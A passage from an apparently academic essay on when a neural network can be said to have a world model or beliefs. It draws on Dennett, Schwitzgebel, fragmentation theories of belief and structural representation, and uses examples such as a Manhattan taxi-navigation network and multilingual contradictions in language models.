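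Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" suggests how to measure "well enough". Data contain a pattern if describing them and correcting the description's errors takes fewer bits than listing them. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about a town. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits. If a single map predicts all but 30 of them, listing the exceptions takes about 200 bits, so the map is worth attributing if describing it takes fewer than about 800. With 110 exceptions the list takes about 500 bits, and with 500 it takes about 1,000, so the map saves nothing.

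This standard allows many contradictions, with no fixed limit. Dennett also accepted that two observers might describe the same behaviour with different maps, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no further fact about which map is right.

Interpretationism can't distinguish networks that behave alike. A lookup table that gave consistent answers about the town would count as having beliefs about it, while a network with a good map of the town might not if it kept losing track of its position. This standard is reasonable if we only want to predict what a network will do, but it leaves open whether the network contains a map.

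### Beliefs with no yes-or-no answer

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, argues that many questions about what someone believes have no yes-or-no answer. His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. People associate this belief with a cluster of dispositions, such as tending to say that there is beer, look in the fridge when wanting one, offer some to a thirsty guest, conclude that the fridge isn't empty, and feel surprised if it is. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Someone with all of them has the belief and someone with none lacks it, but if someone has only some of them, it may be wrong to say either.

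Failing to show a disposition that goes with a belief counts less against attributing the belief if there is an excuse. For example, a stingy host who hides his beer still believes it is there. Schwitzgebel considers excusing every failure confined to narrow circumstances, but decides that this adds nothing to saying that the dispositions hold "all else being equal". He regards faulty reasoning as a weaker excuse that can leave it vague what the person believes.

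The random-walk taxi network's illegal turns occur mostly in situations that ordinary rides seldom reach, so its failures are fairly contained. But they come from the network's own processing, so on this account they are excused only weakly, if at all. Schwitzgebel's clusters also include conscious experiences, such as the surprise at the empty fridge. If networks have no experiences, they can match only the rest of the cluster.

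The larger problem is that no one can predict behavior from the label "in between." Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, imagine a witness who confidently picks bearded men out of police lineups but describes a beardless man to the sketch artist. A second witness does the reverse. Both are in between believing and not believing that the culprit had a beard, yet they will behave differently at the next lineup.

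### Several maps in one mind

Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Both fragments included the belief that the street and the railroad were parallel, but only one had the street running east–west, and only the other had the railroad running north–south. For Lewis, a person believes something if at least one fragment contains it. So he believed each of the three claims, but not all three together, because no fragment contained them all. When he noticed the conflict, he concluded that both ran northeast–southwest.

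Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, explains why a single inconsistent set of beliefs describes Lewis less well than two consistent maps. Someone who believed in an impossible Princeton might choose directions at random or give up on finding the station. In Egan's version of the story, Lewis behaves sensibly, using one map on Nassau Street and the other on the train. Egan uses the philosopher Seth Yalcin's comparison of a person's beliefs to an atlas from which the person selects a map. A list of the maps isn't a complete description, though, because someone who used Lewis's two maps the other way round would have the same atlas but point in different directions from Lewis.

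More than one map can guide a person's behaviour in the same situation. Robert Stalnaker, who also developed this kind of theory, gives the example of a shrewd chess player who gives terrible advice about chess. In Egan's version, he plays well while giving the bad advice, so a full description must specify which behaviour each map guides, as well as when.

Fragmentation theories also cover cases without conflict, in which a person can use a piece of information for one task but not for another. Elga and Rayo compare this to a phone book, which makes it easy to find Beatrice Ogden's number but very hard to find out whose number 545-3899 is. In their example, Jack can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but he can't name the person who lives in 23-H. They describe such people with an *access table*, which lists the information available in each kind of situation. We need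 a similar table to describe how GPT-4o wrote a word that didn't rhyme in the poem and then recognized the mistake, since its information about rhyme was available for judging the poem but not for writing it.

Access tables are designed to be neutral about mechanism. Suppose a language model places the station east of the river when prompted in English and west of it when prompted in Russian. Its table would be the same whether it had two maps (plural models) or one map that it misread in Russian (an access failure), so the table describes the contradiction accurately but doesn't show which of the two produced it.

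Egan argues that if new evidence changed every fragment, the fragments would grow more alike, so fragments that last must update at least partly separately. Researchers could test for this by training the model in English on the news that the station has moved, then asking about it in Russian. If the Russian answer stayed the same, two maps would explain it better than one misread map, although newly learned facts can also fail to carry over for other reasons.

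These theories differ on how coherent each fragment has to be. Lewis was inclined to think that a fragment contains everything that follows logically from its contents. On that view, a fragment with a single contradiction would contain every claim. Others have used fragmentation to explain why people don't know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue that Stalnaker's version of that explanation fails even if minds are fragmented. Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) proposes a weaker requirement, local coherence, under which only obvious logical facts become available as attention shifts. A network's maps would be more likely to meet this requirement.

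Egan argues that fragmentation can benefit a mind that has an unreliable way of forming beliefs, because beliefs kept in one fragment misdirect less of its behaviour.

### Fragments invented to fit the answers

In *Against fragmentation* (2014), Norby argues that fragmentation theories of belief give empty explanations. On these theories, a person acts on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But Norby finds no account of what it is for a fragment to be active except that the person acts as if its contents were true. The explanation then amounts only to the claim that people act as if something were true when they are disposed to act as if it were true.

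Suppose researchers ask a language model in ten different contexts whether the station is east of the river. Two fragments, one with the station to the east and one with it to the west, can explain any of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible series of answers, because the researchers can assign each context to whichever fragment matches the answer. Since this explanation would fit any series, the fact that it fits the actual answers is no evidence for it. It also fails Dennett's test, because recording the ten assignments takes ten bits, as many as recording the answers.

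The situation changes if the researchers choose the split before they ask the questions. They might predict "east" in five new English contexts and "west" in five new Russian ones. Only one of the 1,024 possible series of answers fits this prediction, so a model that answered by coin flips would have about a 0.1 percent chance of matching it.

That figure depends on how many errors the researchers allow and how many splits they try. A model with two maps may occasionally err, so they might accept at least nine correct predictions out of ten. Coin flips would do that well 11 times in 1,024, or about 1.1 percent of the time. If the researchers instead required a perfect match but tried 50 different splits on the same answers, the chance that one would fit by luck would rise to 4.9 percent. If they tried all 1,024, one would be certain to fit, so a match would be no evidence that the model has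 two maps.

A model might also guess with a bias instead of flipping a fair coin, for example by saying "east" 80 percent of the time in any language. It would match a prediction of nine "easts" and one "west" about once in 37 tries, but a prediction of five and five only about once in 9,500, so a balanced split is a better test.

Smolin and Wilder faced the same problem when they tried to predict a model's answers from one hidden degree of belief. They note that a single number can encode any behaviour if the rule for turning it into answers is flexible enough. So they restricted the rule, fitted it on some domains and ways of framing a decision, and tested it on others. For the most capable models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the answers.

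Norby argues that successful predictions of this kind don't require the fragments, because researchers who know which circumstances bring out which answers can predict the answers from the circumstances alone. In the example, the language of the question would be enough.

Saying that a network has two maps of the town is enough to predict its answers to the question researchers have already asked. But two maps would also make related answers switch together, such as where the station is and whether a bridge is needed. If each belief about the town had its own trigger, there would be no reason to expect this. The idea of a fragment is useful when many beliefs switch together, because otherwise it only redescribes the separate switches.

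Norby gives good reasons to expect that related facts in a person's memory switch on separately. A picture of an octopus can remind someone of facts about octopuses but not spiders, even though both may belong to the same memory system for animals. This is a serious objection to treating human fragments as parts of the mind, but researchers can test whether a network's answers switch together.

He also objects that the theory makes belief too easy. Someone might know that a man's tooth isn't gold and still talk about "the man with the gold tooth" to keep a conversation going. They act as if the tooth were gold, but they don't believe it. Similarly, a language model that writes a story in which a town's station is in the west need not have a second map of the real town. Elga and Rayo can avoid this result, because on their view information isn't a belief just by being available in one situation.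 The access table must predict enough of the dispositions that people associate with the belief. But "enough" is as vague here as it is for Schwitzgebel.

They also say to divide the situations in an access table finely enough to cover as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarsely enough to keep the description systematic. Egan mentions a stricter option, requiring fragments to correspond to the mind's actual representations. This is hard to check in people, but researchers can look inside a network.

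### When a structure is a map of something

Looking inside a network helps only if we have a standard for what counts as a map. In theories of structural representation, the relations among the parts of a map mirror the relations among the things it represents, and the system uses this correspondence. Nicholas Shea developed the idea in "Exploitable isomorphism and structural representation" (2014). Williams takes it up for language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025).

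Correspondence by itself is almost no evidence of a world model. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world, that any collection with the right number of members has any structure if you are free to choose the relations.

For example, any five activation patterns in a network can be numbered from 1 to 5 in any order. If we define two patterns as neighbours when their numbers are consecutive, the patterns correspond perfectly to the five-cell line. There are 5! = 120 ways to number them, so there are 120 perfect correspondences, the same number as for five pebbles.

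Nearly all of these disappear if we define the relation by what the network does. For example, we can say that one pattern leads to another if the network goes from the first to the second when it receives an R. If this produces the chain c → a → e → b → d, only one of the 120 numberings matches the effect of R on the line, the one that makes c cell 1 and d cell 5. If the network goes wrong at one link, no numbering fits completely, but the best one still gets three of the four transitions right, so the correspondence can be a matter of degree.

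The network also has to use the correspondence. Beckmann and Queloz summarize the conditions that Williams and another philosopher have proposed. To represent something, a feature must play a causal role in the mechanisms behind the network's reliable behaviour towards that thing, and the network must use the feature in a way that explains its success. On the line, pattern d would have to make the network avoid R, and this would have to be part of why its moves are legal.

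Beckmann and colleagues argue that the random-walk taxi network meets both conditions. They cite its encoding of intersections and streets as evidence of correspondence, and the edits that moved the taxi's encoded position as evidence of use. But those edits test intersections one at a time. A network with 4,516 separate labels, each tied to its own legal moves and its own bearing to the destination, could pass without using any connection between them. When the researchers erased the network's earlier position estimates, it could no longer work out the taxi's current position. This is better evidence that the network uses the connections, because getting from an earlier position to the current one requires information about where each move leads.

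The same network's intersection directions also correspond to the intersections' locations, but the network may not use this correspondence. A linear function of these directions predicts the latitude and longitude of intersections left out of the fitting, with an R² of 0.988 for each. The same method works much less well on an untrained network. Beckmann and colleagues found no evidence that the network navigates by these coordinates. They do show that it uses the bearing of its destination, and a network that encodes such bearings and nearby connections might encode coordinates as a by-product.

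A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that the structure represents Manhattan. The network receives and produces only tokens, so the structure may instead represent patterns in lists of turns. The difference is slight for this network, because the legal lists and the street connections determine each other. It matters more for language models, because text about a city reflects what people find worth mentioning, and a model can predict such text well while getting distances wrong.

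A map must also be able to be wrong. If an activation pattern represented whatever caused it, a network could never encode the wrong intersection. Beckmann and Queloz report an argument that training solves this problem. On this argument, training preserves internal states because of what they contribute to the network's performance, and this gives them a function, much as natural selection gives the heart the function of pumping blood. A state whose function is to indicate one intersection is then in error if it becomes active at another.

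### Maps, beliefs and understanding

A network can have a map in this sense without having beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for finding beliefs inside a language model.

- *Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right about things the model can be expected to know.
- *Coherence* means that it roughly obeys logic and probability, so that a claim and its negation don't both come out as likely.
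- *Uniformity* means that the model represents belief in the same way across subjects.
- *Use* means that the representation influences what the model does.

Herrmann and Levinstein expect many internal structures to be approximately coherent, so coherence alone is not enough for attribution. For example, a feature that tracked what most people would say could be about as coherent as one that tracked what the model takes to be true. Accuracy and use help narrow the choice. Uniformity comes in degrees, and if it is high, researchers could find the representation in one subject area and then read it in others.

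Uniformity concerns how a model represents belief, not whether its beliefs agree, so a model with fragmented beliefs can satisfy it. A model could mark every claim it accepts with the same feature and still accept that the station is east of the river in English and west of it in Russian. It could also use a different feature for each language and never contradict itself. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that they depart from popular accounts of belief, some of which require no internal representation. Interpretationists, for instance, could credit a model with beliefs even if it failed uniformity completely.

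For Beckmann and Queloz, understanding means grasping how things are connected, and it has three levels. At the level of concepts, a network has one feature that responds to the many ways a thing can appear, such as different descriptions of the same bridge. At the level of the state of the world, it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. At the level of principles, it has a compact mechanism that covers many facts it would otherwise have to memorize.

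Some of the evidence for the level of principles comes from *grokking*, in which a network that has long only memorized its training data suddenly starts getting new cases right. Its internal complexity usually falls as this happens, but the memorized facts and rules of thumb need not disappear. Beckmann and Queloz argue that one model can use mechanisms from several levels, so it makes more sense to ask which mechanism handles a given task than how much the model understands in general.

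The random-walk taxi network has something like a concept of each intersection, because very different routes to it produce the same direction in the activations. It also tracks the taxi's position, though not always reliably. It is less clear whether the network has a principle. For each compass direction, a single linear function predicts the next intersection fairly well, even at intersections the function wasn't trained on. The network may have learned a general rule about Manhattan's layout, or it may have learned each street separately and encoded the result in its activations.

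Its beliefs are harder to establish. It can't say where it is, answer a question about a street, or show surprise at a closed road, so it has very few of the dispositions that Schwitzgebel associates with belief. A language model that has merely memorized the capitals of Europe is nearly the opposite case. It has no map, but it can correct someone who gets the capital of France wrong and advise a tourist accordingly.

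So a contradiction can count against one of these attributions without counting against the others. If the language model gave two different capitals for France, that would be evidence against a settled belief about the capital, but not against any map the model may have. When the taxi network makes an illegal turn because it has lost its place, it fails to track the state of the world, but its map of the streets may still be accurate.

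### A threshold, a score or a profile

Even when it is clear what to attribute, researchers must still choose how to report it. A threshold gives a yes-or-no verdict, which is best when a decision depends on the answer. Ren and colleagues, for example, had to determine whether a model believed a fact before they could count its press statement as a lie, so they required consistent answers to neutral questions.

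Whether a network counts as having a map can depend on where the threshold for coherence is set. Beckmann and colleagues tested whether moving the taxi's encoded position to an intersection changed the next move as predicted. It did so at least once for 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test, in more than half of the scenes for 94.0 percent, and in every scene for only 65.8 percent. All three figures come from the same network, and nothing about maps in general determines which threshold to use.

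A graded score avoids the sudden change from "no" to "yes". *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021) argues for one when discussing what happens when someone grasps a logical consequence of their beliefs. Requiring the insight to reach every fragment would be extremely strict, so it may be better to give more credit the more widely it spreads. A score also makes it easier to follow a network through training or compare many networks.

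But a single score has to combine different abilities, and the weight given to each can determine the result. The table compares the large taxi network with a smaller one that Beckmann and colleagues also trained on random walks.

| Measure | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections where position edits usually work | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Next intersection read by a probe | 89.2% | 81.9% |
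| Exact set of legal moves | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Difficult trips without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 96.7% |
| Success with adversarial detours | 63.1% | 77.5% |

The large network averages 87.4 percent across all five measures, and the small one averages 88.3 percent. Without the detours, the averages are 93.5 percent for the large network and 91.0 percent for the small one. Neither average shows that the small network drives better even though its map scores lower on the first three measures.

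A profile reports the measures separately, as the table does. It is the most useful form for explaining a contradiction, because hypotheses about why a network errs differ mainly in which ability has failed. For example, someone trying to improve the large network could see from its profile that its position tracking needs more work than its map.

Profiles also have drawbacks. They don't rank networks unless one is better on every measure, and they need many more experiments than a single behavioural test. Their entries can also depend on hidden thresholds. In the table, position edits "usually work" at an intersection if they succeed in more than half of the scenes there, and a stricter rule would lower that entry for the large network from 94.0 to 65.8 percent.

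A profile also covers only the abilities that someone thought to measure. Researchers could fairly easily list the abilities needed to navigate Manhattan by taxi: identifying intersections, knowing the streets, tracking position and heading for the destination. Nobody has a comparable list of what a language model would need to have a world model of medicine or of a friendship.
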